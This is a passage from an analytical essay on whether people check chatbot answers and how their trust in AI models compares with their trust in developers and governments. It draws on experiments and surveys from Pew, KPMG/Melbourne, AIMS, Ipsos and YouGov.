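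Expressions of doubt did little to prompt checking in real conversations either. Biswas and Lin estimate that, relative to moving on, users were about 10 per cent more likely to ask for support after a hedged answer and about 4 per cent more likely to dispute it. Expressions of certainty may have a larger effect. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answers together with its stated confidence became noticeably more confident.

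A friendly tone can make people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, even though tone is unrelated to accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot wrote neutrally to some participants, while for the rest it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When its answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the friendly version. This estimate is imprecise, since the reported standard error allows anything from a very small increase to a nearly fourfold one. The friendly style had no significant effect on participants' overall accuracy or on whether they checked the answers. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the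 chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its manner, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

Warmth seems to change how people feel about a chatbot more than how capable they think it is. Adolescents in *I am here for you* (2025) trusted a chatbot that talked like a companion more than one that was open about being a machine (3.95 vs. 3.64). They also felt much closer to it, but did not find it significantly more helpful. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study across several countries, human-like design made a chatbot seem more human but not more competent or intelligent. The design's effects on trust differed between groups of users.

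Developers can also make a chatbot too familiar. Participants in *CompanionSim* (2026) trusted a chatbot less when its replies claimed a relationship with them. They may have read the claim as flattery or a sales technique. If so, they were already thinking about why someone had built the chatbot to talk that way.

### How often people check

In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of the cases where they responded to something checkable. Users who checked an answer in another browser tab without saying so would count as accepting it, so the true rate of checking may be higher. But many of the conversations came from people who chose to share them, and these people may not be typical users.

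How much users check an AI's answers depends more on the person and the task than on the answers themselves. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem were well over twice as likely to fall into that tenth as conversations about writing. Yazan and colleagues, who used a browser extension to record which pages people opened, found an even sharper split, with 82 of their 199 participants consulting ordinary websites on every question and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

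Trust in chatbots made a large difference. People who trusted them more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so a good or bad experience with the chatbot may have affected the ratings.

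The largest body of evidence on whether people check AI output at work is a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-six per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, and 56 per cent reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66 per cent figure is a share of employees, not of answers, so it includes people who check most of the answers they get and accept the rest unchecked.

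Selective checking would also explain an odd result in KPMG's full report (2025). Employees with AI training were more likely than others to use AI in complacent or inappropriate ways (63 per cent against 46), but also more likely to engage critically with it most of the time (53 per cent against 40). They seem to have learned both how to check AI answers and when to skip checking.

### What repeated success does to checking

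It can make sense for users to check AI answers less. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, exceeds the time and effort it takes. Suppose an employee believes that a chatbot gets one summary in twenty wrong, that a mistake would take her an hour to fix, and that a check takes ten minutes. Each check would save her three minutes on average, less than the time she spent on it. If a mistake would take ten hours to fix, each check would save her half an hour on average and be worthwhile.

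After a run of good answers, a user expects fewer errors and has less reason to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

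But people can learn only from the errors they notice. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent, a system that writes and runs code by itself. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed all the automatic tests the participants could see. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and remained highly confident after reviewing the code.

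An employee in this position would count the silent failures as successes, so her record would overstate how well the tool performs. This matters for what Zucker calls process-based trust, which comes from past dealings. A user who accepts two years of AI answers about rashes, tax and medicines may never find out how many were wrong, whereas someone who lends a neighbour a ladder learns whether he returns it. The answers she has the most trouble judging are also the ones she is most likely to count wrongly as successes.

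Use also tends to spread to the tasks where checking is hardest. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed a group of users for six months. By the end, all of them used ChatGPT and 95.7 per cent used it daily. They consulted AI on 74 per cent of difficult problems and 57 per cent of simple ones. The findings don't cover people who gave up on the technology, but they are consistent with people adopting AI for easy tasks and gradually using it for harder ones.

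Built-in checks do not necessarily stop users from accepting AI answers on trust. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program for reviewing research papers that required users to confirm its work at set points. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants still reported high trust in its summaries without any further checking.

### Heavy use without stated trust

People can use AI all day without trusting it, because much of what they ask of chatbots matters little. A user who wants ten names for a cat loses nothing if eight are bad. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they would not use AI output directly for important tasks. People may also use AI they don't trust because correcting a quick draft can take less time than writing from scratch.

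How easily users can check an answer also matters. A programmer can run the code, and a cook can taste the sauce. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which users worried little about made-up answers because they thought they could always look things up. Someone like this may accurately say that they do not trust the chatbot, because they intend to check its answers. The experiments suggest that they often will not, and will then act just like someone who trusts it completely.

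People may have little choice about using AI at work, so their use reflects pressure from employers and competitors more than their opinion of the model. Another interviewee said that people who do not use AI will fall behind those who do. In the 47-country survey, 42 per cent of employees in advanced economies and 56 per cent in emerging ones worried about being left behind if they did not use it, and 43 per cent said they sometimes or often felt unable to complete their work without it.

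People who say they distrust AI may also be thinking of something other than its answers. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that trust in AI can mean trust in a system's reliability, in institutions, in developers, or in human-like systems such as chatbots. Someone can therefore distrust an AI's developers and still think its answers are good.

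Using an AI tool shows that a person expected to do better with it than without it, given the alternatives at the time. Use is stronger evidence of trust when a lot is at stake, when the person could easily have asked someone else, and when they could have checked the answer but chose not to. Ding and colleagues borrow Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop watching them, and they found that people who checked an answer's citations also rated the answer as less trustworthy. Not checking is weaker evidence of trust among people who don't know how to check, since they would leave an answer unchecked whether or not they trusted it.

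Chatbots' popularity therefore cannot refute Knowles and Richards, who hold that the public will not trust AI until enforceable rules are in place. Many users may rely on chatbots only for things that do not matter. The father's injection is much better evidence of trust, because he had a lot to lose and did not check the answer. The clinic had closed, but he could have driven to a hospital. He probably trusted something, but we cannot tell what from his behaviour.

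### Which object the cues point to

Explanations, hedges and emojis are features of the output, so they don't show the father how the company tests its models or whether any official has examined them. If he goes by these cues, he is most directly trusting the model, or even just this particular reply.

Kim and colleagues' results support this reading. Theta was fictional, so it had no regulator and no developer with a reputation, yet participants agreed with it 67 to 83 per cent of the time. These rates overstate their reliance on it, since people who guessed would have agreed half the time and many would have chosen the plausible wrong answers unaided. Still, explanations and sources changed how often people agreed, even though participants knew nothing about who had made the model.

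Sources and appeals to authority direct users' trust to something other than the model. A participant who followed a link and overruled Theta trusted the linked website more than the model. A chatbot's mention of paediatric guidelines encourages the father to trust medicine, as Giddens's account of expert systems would suggest. Biały and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where trust in a diagnostic system may come partly from trust in the health service that uses it.

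People's existing habits suggest that they trust chatbots as a class. When asked about the chatbot in the experiment, one of Yazan and colleagues' participants explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". That person had applied an opinion of one product to another. For such a user, the particular model or company may not matter very much.

Users may still trust the developer, and experts sometimes mention the people behind a model when explaining why they rely on it. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a team of cancer doctors and data scientists who built AI models to predict outcomes for patients with head and neck cancer. The team's clinicians said they trusted the models because of rigorous testing on data from several international centres. The paper connects this with an earlier suggestion that users may trust the organisation behind a model. These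 doctors were unusually well placed to know about the testing because their own team had built the models.

Ordinary users may have a similar faith without noticing it. If everyone in an experiment assumes that a large company would not release a dangerous chatbot, the assumption raises reliance equally in every group, so an experiment that varies only the answer cannot detect it. Asking people might not reveal it either. Yazan and colleagues' participants hardly mentioned the chatbot's friendliness, which seems to have swayed some of them, and a company's good name is even easier to overlook because it does not appear in the reply. If asked why he believed the chatbot, a father would probably mention its clear answer and good record. A researcher would need the reliance test to find out whether he was also relying on the company.

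## Do people trust the model more than its maker or its overseers?

People who don't mention the company when they explain why they believed a chatbot may still have an opinion of the company, and pollsters can find out by asking them to rate it. In the United States, AI systems tend to get the highest trust ratings, followed by companies and then the government. The gaps are mostly small, though, and the order can change with the country and the wording of the question.

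### Companies and government in the United States

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 about both companies and government. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly.

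These totals show that some Americans rate the two differently, but not how many. At least 8 per cent of respondents must have doubted the government but not the companies, because the two figures differ by that much. The share who doubted only one of the two could be as high as 74 per cent, because opposite judgements cancel out in the totals.

Pew found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots, 24 per cent used them daily, and 20 per cent used them for medical advice. These figures don't measure trust, because people often use chatbots without trusting them. Pew did not ask people to rate chatbots, and its closest question was whether chatbots affect how informed people are. Twenty-eight per cent of all adults said chatbots helped, 5 per cent said they hurt, and 16 per cent said they did neither. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, well over half of users thought chatbots kept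 them better informed, and about one in ten thought the opposite.

The Americans who use chatbots may not be the ones who doubt the companies behind them, so it may be wrong to conclude that Americans trust chatbots but not their makers. If the doubters were mostly non-users, as few as 8 per cent of adults could both use chatbots and doubt the companies. The true overlap is probably much larger, because the groups that use AI most are not the most favourable to it. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

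Confidence in companies has not risen as chatbot use has grown. The share of adults who used chatbots grew from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question, which may account for part of the increase. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in companies stayed at 59 per cent, and the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 62 to 67 per cent. If greater confidence in companies led people to use chatbots, or good experiences with chatbots raised confidence in companies, we would expect the 59 per cent figure to have fallen. However, supporters of the two main parties moved in opposite directions, so the flat total may hide such an effect among some people.

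Newer figures are consistent with this but cover a wider group. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of US adults in November 2026 had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group in the question. These leaders include people who run social networks and online shops, so the low figure may have little to do with AI.

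### Trust in AI across 47 countries

The survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which also supplied the figures on employees who accept AI output unchecked, has the widest coverage. The University of Melbourne researchers, working with the accounting firm KPMG, questioned 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, about a thousand in each country. To measure trust in an AI system, they asked whether people would rely on its output and share information with it.

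Forty-six per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI, 35 per cent were unwilling, and 19 per cent were neither willing nor unwilling. The last two groups make up the 54 per cent counted as wary of trusting AI, so that figure does not mean that most people distrust it.

Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Of those asked about AI in healthcare, 52 per cent were willing to trust it, compared with 44 per cent for generative AI and 42 per cent for AI in hiring and promotion. Healthcare AI was the most trusted in 42 of the 47 countries. Respondents in the healthcare group read that doctors use the AI to inform their decisions, so they may have been expressing trust in doctors as much as in software. Someone who consults a chatbot without a doctor is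 closer to the respondents who were asked about generative AI.

People also had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety and ethics. Sixty-five per cent agreed that AI systems are technically able (accurate, reliable and helpful), but only 52 per cent agreed that they are safe and ethical to use. In Finland, where trust was very low, half of respondents thought AI provided a helpful service and only a third thought it safe and secure. In Egypt, where trust was high, the figures were 83 and 72 per cent.

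This difference may reflect separate opinions of the model and the developer. Accuracy is a quality of the model, whereas privacy depends largely on what companies do with the data they collect. A father could believe that a chatbot knows how insulin works and still worry about who will see his daughter's medical details. But respondents who doubted that AI is safe may also have been thinking of dangerous answers, which would be the model's fault. The safety questions covered fairness and harm too, for which people might blame the model, the developer, or the hospital or employer that uses it.

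Gillespie and colleagues asked separately how much confidence people had in various bodies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The table shows the shares with high and low confidence. The rest had moderate confidence.

| Body | High confidence, advanced economies | Low confidence, advanced economies | High confidence, emerging economies | Low confidence, emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
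| Universities and research institutions | 50% | 15% | 58% | 12% |
| Healthcare institutions | 41% | 22% | 47% | 20% |
| Big technology companies | 30% | 36% | 55% | 16% |
| Commercial organisations | 23% | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| Government | 26% | 42% | 39% | 35% |

Respondents had more confidence in universities and hospitals than in companies or governments, which fits Giddens's view that people put their faith in expert knowledge. They had more confidence in big technology companies than in governments in both groups of countries, and the gap was much wider in emerging economies. More than 90 per cent of people in China, India and Nigeria had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 46 per cent in New Zealand. In the United States, at least half of respondents had low confidence in the government, consistent with Pew's finding.

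Whether people trusted AI more than the companies that make it depends on whether "moderate confidence" in a company counts as trust. In advanced economies, 39 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, while 30 per cent had high confidence in big technology companies and 64 per cent had at least moderate confidence in them. In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, 55 per cent had high confidence in the companies, and 84 per cent had at least moderate confidence. The scale for AI ran from unwilling to willing, with a neutral answer in the middle. The middle answer for companies was "moderate confidence", which means some confidence but may not be enough to call trust.

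The government row measures trust in governments as developers and users of AI, as when a tax office runs a chatbot, rather than as regulators. On regulation, Gillespie and colleagues asked whether existing laws and safeguards are enough to make the use of AI safe, and 43 per cent of respondents thought so. Slightly more, 46 per cent, were willing to trust AI, so on these figures people trusted AI and the rules that govern it to about the same degree.

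Trust in AI fell as use grew in the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed both in late 2022 and in their newer survey. The share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy dropped from 63 to 56 per cent, and the share willing to rely on them dropped from 52 to 43 per cent, while the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people learned more about the limits of AI by using it. This is plausible, but they questioned different people in the two surveys, so they could not follow how anyone's opinion changed with experience. News about AI may also have made non-users more suspicious.

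### Trust in the parts of an AI system

An older American survey, Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), came closer to asking about models, developers and regulators together. It is a project of the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to non-human minds. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the version that 1,099 US adults from online panels answered between May and July 2023. The researchers told respondents that an AI system has many parts and asked how much they trusted six of them: the training data, the algorithm, the output, the companies, the engineers and the governments.

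*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) later reported average scores from the survey, in which respondents rated their trust on a slider from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The averages were 3.09 for governments, 3.42 for companies, and 3.99 for large language models, the type of AI behind modern chatbots. The gap between governments and companies is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so individual scores varied far more than those two averages differed.

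The score for language models is not directly comparable with the other two. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I trust large language models" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A 4 on this scale means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, whereas a 4 on the slider means a middling amount of trust. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, which may push up scores in the agreement format. The average of 3.99 therefore shows that Americans were neutral about language models in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted the models more than the companies.

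The slider item on output gives a fairer comparison, because respondents rated it in the same way as companies and governments. Pauketat and colleagues found some trust in the output, the algorithm, the training data and the engineers, and low trust in governments. This supports the view that Americans trusted AI systems more than the governments that oversee them. It also suggests that people may view a company's engineers differently from the company.

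The name researchers give a system also matters. The average score for "chatbots" was 3.75, compared with 3.99 for "large language models", even though the best-known chatbot of 2023, ChatGPT, ran on a large language model. Some respondents may have pictured the simple programs that answer customers' questions on shopping sites. This 0.24-point difference was not much less than the 0.33-point difference between companies and governments.

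Most respondents in 2023 were also judging something they had never used. Gottfried and colleagues report that 18 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT in that year, compared with 44 per cent in 2026. The AIMS answers therefore reflect first impressions more than experience, and they may no longer describe how Americans see chatbots.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 and found that, on average, 54 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI from Stanford University's HAI institute, includes the results. Trust was lowest in the United States (31 per cent), Japan (32 per cent) and Hungary (33 per cent), and highest in Singapore (81 per cent) and Indonesia (76 per cent). In Great Britain it was 39 per cent.

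In the same survey, 55 per cent of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people, and 48 per cent trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Averaged across countries, trust in AI and trust in governments were practically equal, and trust in companies was lowest. In the American surveys, however, people trusted the government less than they trusted companies.

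However, the Ipsos questions differed in more than the object of trust. People who doubt that companies will protect their data might trust the same companies to build an accurate chatbot. When Gillespie and colleagues asked the same question about several bodies, whether they would develop and use AI for the public good, respondents trusted companies more than governments, even in advanced economies. The surveys therefore do not settle whether people around the world trust developers or regulators more. They do show that American opinion does not reliably predict opinion elsewhere, especially on regulators.

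National differences also suggest that many people answer questions about AI regulation based on their opinion of the government. Singapore's regulators may do better work than America's, but few people in either country know enough to judge. An American who dislikes the current administration will probably say he distrusts it to regulate AI, even if he can't name an agency that does so. His answer is still a rating of the regulator, but it reflects his politics much more than his views on AI.

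### Polls on AI companies and their leaders in 2026

British polls from 2026 focus on the companies. In *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, Hale (2026) reported on 2 October that three in five Britons were not fans of the leading AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. This suggests that Britons do not see AI as an obviously harmful industry, even though most have a negative opinion of it.

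Britons seem no more positive about AI itself. In a separate YouGov poll, 60 per cent of UK adults said they did not trust AI much or at all. Twenty per cent said their trust had risen over the past year, 24 per cent said it had fallen, and half said it had stayed the same. No sector, not even technology, had more people who trusted AI than distrusted it. About three in five Britons distrust AI, and a similar share are negative about AI companies, so these polls give no sign that people prefer the product to its makers. But "AI" in such a question could mean anything from a chatbot to facial recognition by the police, so someone who distrusts it may still believe ChatGPT's answers about insulin.

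A survey reported in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* (August 2026) found that young people were also suspicious of leading AI figures and that nearly half expected AI to harm their careers. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 about their trust in nine technology leaders on AI. Such polls measure trust in individuals rather than in developers. A chief executive may be better known for political views or wealth than for the company's products, and people who dislike the executive may not know which chatbot the company makes.

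### What a trust rating measures

Everett and colleagues' question, "Trust which AI to do what?", applies to companies and regulators too. In November 2026, a daily poll, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), asked Americans about the heads of the major AI companies without mentioning any task, so one respondent might have thought about honesty in interviews and another about control over dangerous technology. An earlier British poll, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), asked more specifically whether AI companies can control their models well enough to stop people from using them to steal confidential data. A respondent could doubt that and still trust the same companies on medical advice.

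Trust ratings can depend as much on the task as on who or what is being trusted. In the 47-country survey, trust in AI was 10 points higher for healthcare than for hiring and promotion, and the gap between trust in AI's ability and trust in its safety was 13 points. The gap between companies and government in Pew's survey was only 8 points, and Pew asked about different tasks, responsible development for companies and effective regulation for government. Someone who believes Congress is too slow to regulate anything well might rate government lower without thinking that officials are less honest than executives.

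The AIMS survey shows the same problem with governments. Respondents' average rating was only 3.09 for trust in governments, but 4.79 out of 7 for whether governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively. About half also said yes when asked simply whether governments have the power to regulate AI, judging by the published average and spread of the answers. Many Americans evidently thought the government could regulate AI but did not trust it, so a survey that asked only about power would have made regulators look more trusted than they were.

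Some survey questions combine trust in a chatbot with trust in whoever runs it. In October 2026, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans whether they would trust a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about government services. People who like chatbots and dislike the government might give the same lukewarm answer as people who feel the reverse. The question may be useful to an agency planning to launch a chatbot, but the answers cannot separate trust in chatbots from trust in the government.

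Small changes in wording and method also produce different results for the same object of trust. An Ipsos survey in spring 2025 found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In a Pew survey that spring, 44 per cent trusted it to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Public opinion is unlikely to have shifted by 13 points within a few months. "Responsibly" and "effectively" mean different things, and the two organisations used different samples and possibly different answer options. A difference of this size between two polls is therefore weak evidence that people trust one object more than another, unless the same people answered both questions on the same scale.

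#### Familiar and unfamiliar names

People find it easier to rate companies they know. Gillespie and colleagues explained "big technology companies" by listing Apple, Facebook/Meta, Google/Alphabet, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent. OpenAI was the only one whose main business was AI. Respondents may have based their ratings on products such as the iPhone, Facebook or Google Maps, which could affect the rating for AI developers even if respondents hadn't thought about AI.

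Developers of less popular chatbots have the opposite difficulty. In Pew's 2026 survey, 44 per cent of US adults used ChatGPT, 24 per cent used Google's Gemini, and only 6 per cent used Anthropic's Claude. Most people who rate Anthropic would have to rely on the news or guess. Low trust in an unfamiliar company could mean that people think badly of it, or only that they see no reason to trust a company they have never heard of. The second attitude should change much more easily when people learn about the company.

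Researchers can check whether people really know the names in a survey by including invented ones. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents whether they had heard of OpenAI, Anthropic and other names from the field, along with three invented ones, including a company called "Talos Systems". If many people claim to have heard of an invented company, researchers can discount claims to have heard of the real ones. Pollsters who ask people to rate AI companies by name could use the same method to find out how many respondents are rating companies they know nothing about.

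#### Online panels

Many of these surveys use online panels, groups of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires over the internet. The panels leave out people without internet access, and their members may be more comfortable with new technology than their neighbours. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were more urban and better educated than the population. Nigeria also had the highest trust in AI of all 47 countries, at 79 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between advanced and emerging economies held after they allowed for age and education. This reduces the concern about unrepresentative samples, but the survey still cannot show what people who never go online think.

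The panels probably distort comparisons between countries more than comparisons between objects of trust. If a panel attracts people who like technology, they may rate both AI and technology companies highly, and the gap between the two could still be about right. The gap between companies and governments is more likely to be distorted, because an interest in technology would not obviously make people rate governments higher. The panels are least representative in emerging economies, where big technology companies also had their largest lead over governments, so part of that lead may come from who took the survey.

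Most of the research also comes from a few rich countries. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concentrates on North America and Europe and warns against assuming that its findings hold elsewhere. For example, 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, compared with 81 per cent of Singaporeans.

#### People who do not know

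Many people have no settled opinion about AI regulation. In a 2025 survey of all 50 US states cited by Stanford HAI, about a third of respondents were not sure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. When a questionnaire has no "not sure" option, these people must skip the question or choose an answer, often the middle of the scale. Pew's table on confidence leaves out people who gave other answers, so although 67 per cent lacked confidence in the government, we can't assume that the remaining 33 per cent had confidence in it.

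People may also answer survey questions without knowing the relevant facts. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country, yet most of them still gave an opinion on whether the existing rules were adequate. Some may have reasoned that they would have heard about it if the government had done enough. Others were probably expressing a general feeling about the government or AI. Someone who assumes that an official must have checked a chatbot would count as satisfied with the rules without knowing what they are.

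The treatment of unsure respondents can affect the results. Pauketat, Bullock and their colleagues asked Americans whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and offered "yes", "no" and "not sure". Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, which gave an average of 3.19. The same average could have come from a public divided between yes and no, or from one in which most people were unsure and hardly anyone said yes. The published standard deviation of 2.40 implies that about 49 per cent said no, 29 per cent were not sure and 22 per cent said yes, so distrust was more widespread than the mildly sceptical average suggests.

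### The result of the rating test

At least some people clearly rate developers and regulators differently, which is all the rating test requires. Pew and the AIMS researchers each found that Americans trust government less than companies, and the AIMS researchers used the same question and scale for both. The difference is modest and not universal. Singaporeans and Americans differ so widely in their views of their own governments that one ranking is unlikely to hold in both countries.

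The evidence that people rate the model above its developer is weaker. The AIMS averages suggest that they do, but the averages come from different scales. In the 47-country survey, the order depends on what counts as trust, and the British polls show no difference. The best evidence is indirect. People consistently rate AI's ability above its safety and ethics, and most American chatbot users say that chatbots keep them informed, while most Americans doubt that companies develop AI responsibly. People who hold both views distinguish how well AI works from how its makers behave, which is most of what the rating test requires. But they may be judging AI's competence in one answer and its effects on society in the other, without thinking about the developer.

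Researchers could settle this with a simple survey. They could ask the same people how much they trust ChatGPT, OpenAI and the federal government to prevent a chatbot from giving parents dangerous advice about insulin, using the same scale for all three and including a "don't know" option. Since the task would be the same for all three, a difference between the ratings would show which one people trusted more to do it.

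## Does trust in developers or regulators carry over to the model?

People can rate a chatbot, its developer and the government differently and still let their opinion of one affect their opinion of the others. Suppose one person rates the chatbot 6 out of 7, its developer 5 and the government 4, while another rates them 4, 3 and 2. Both put them in the same order, but the person who thinks better of the developer and the government also thinks better of the chatbot. Even if thousands of people answered like these two, their ratings would not be enough to show that trust in developers and regulators carries over to the model, because other processes could produce the same ratings. One of those processes could even make people trust AI more because they trust institutions less.

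### Four explanations

Trust transfer means that trust in one thing raises trust in another that people link to it. For example, someone who trusts the officials who approve medicines might trust a chatbot because they assume similar officials supervise it. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, cite earlier research in which trust in public institutions carried over to online public services. Flanders and Nungsari describe a version for AI that they call the stewardship pathway, in which people welcome AI because they expect legitimate institutions to govern it responsibly.

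Substitution means that people trust AI because they distrust the people or institutions it would replace. If doctors twice sent a man's daughter home before anyone diagnosed her diabetes, he might prefer a chatbot's advice to a doctor's, even if he has no reason to trust the chatbot's developer.

Transfer and substitution involve different institutions, so both can happen in the same person. In transfer, trust or distrust of the organizations behind an AI system, such as its developer, carries over to the system. In substitution, people turn to AI because they distrust the organizations whose work it takes over, such as clinics or newspapers. ChatGPT is not an alternative to OpenAI for people who distrust the company, unless they think of the chatbot as independent of it. Governments both regulate AI and do work that AI could take over. Distrust of government might therefore lower a person's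 trust in AI because government regulates it, and raise it because AI could replace some government work.

The ratings could also be correlated because some people are more trusting in general, whether of strangers, shops, officials or gadgets. Optimism about science is another possible explanation. People who think that inventions usually improve life may expect the same of chatbots, and hardly consider who makes or regulates them.

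Researchers can test these explanations against each other. If trust transfers from a regulator, people's opinion of the regulator should predict their trust in the AI systems it oversees better than their trust in other AI systems. If trust reflects a general disposition, that opinion should predict both about equally. Under substitution, the least trusting people should sometimes trust AI most.

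### Confidence in how institutions handle AI

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from the 47-country survey. Gillespie and colleagues sorted respondents' answers into four groups of possible influences on trust in AI. Using structural equation modelling, which fits several linked equations at once, they estimated how strongly each group was associated with trust, holding the other three constant. They also estimated how strongly trust and each group were associated with acceptance of AI, meaning approval of its use in society.

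| Influence | Link with trust in AI | Direct link with acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions and safeguards | .62 | .17 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | .11 | .12 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 |

A larger number means a stronger link, and a minus sign means that trust falls as the influence rises. The coefficients seem to be standardised, since they are compared with one another. If so, two people who differ by one standard deviation in their confidence in institutions, but are otherwise alike, would differ by .62 of a standard deviation in their trust in AI. Together the four influences accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in trust.

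Confidence in institutions was also linked to acceptance indirectly, through trust in AI. The coefficient was .62 from confidence to trust and .43 from trust to acceptance, which gives an indirect link of about .27. Adding the direct link of .17 gives a total of about .44, compared with about .32 for expected benefits.

The institutional score measures whether people think current laws and safeguards are enough to make the use of AI safe. It also measures their confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. Both measures concern how institutions handle AI, so someone who distrusts her government in general could still have a high score. Because the score combines all these bodies, the .62 cannot show how much of the link comes from developers and how much from regulators.

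Part of the link may come from overlap between the questions. The measure of trust in AI includes whether people think AI is "safe and secure to use", and the institutional score includes whether they think the law makes AI safe. Someone who believes AI is safe would probably agree with both without having thought about the law. Many respondents may have judged the adequacy of the law this way, since most knew of no law on AI in their country.

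The direction of influence is also uncertain. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from self-reported answers collected on a single occasion. People who already trust AI may assume that the rules are adequate, or a third factor may affect both opinions. Income is one candidate, since people who are doing well may be content with both the technology and the rules. Among people with high incomes, 69 per cent thought existing regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of those with low incomes, and the high-income group was also about twice as likely to trust AI.

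Changes over time don't fit a simple causal reading either. In the 17 countries with earlier data, trust in AI fell between 2022 and 2024, but the average rating for the adequacy of regulation stayed at 4.0 out of 7, so something else must have lowered trust. A loss of confidence in the companies could be the cause, which would still fit the idea that trust carries over to the model. On these figures, growing concern about risks is a less likely cause, because its coefficient is only −.08.

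### Denmark and Romania

If trust in public institutions in general carried over to AI, we would expect people in countries with well-trusted institutions to trust AI more. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, which differ sharply in both trust in institutions and use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4 per cent of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8 per cent of Romanians. The paper takes its figures on trust in national institutions from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey for the European Commission, and those on AI from the 47-country survey.

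| Share of people who | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| tend to trust the national parliament | 67% | 25% |
| tend to trust the national government | 59% | 31% |
| tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |
| have at least moderate confidence in the government to develop and use AI | about 71% | about 43% |
| think current laws and safeguards make AI safe | 36% | 47% |
| are willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |

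Danes trusted their institutions far more than Romanians did, but they didn't trust AI more. On the two parts of the institutional score, Danes had more confidence in their government's use of AI, in line with their greater trust in government generally, whereas Romanians had a higher opinion of the rules on AI.

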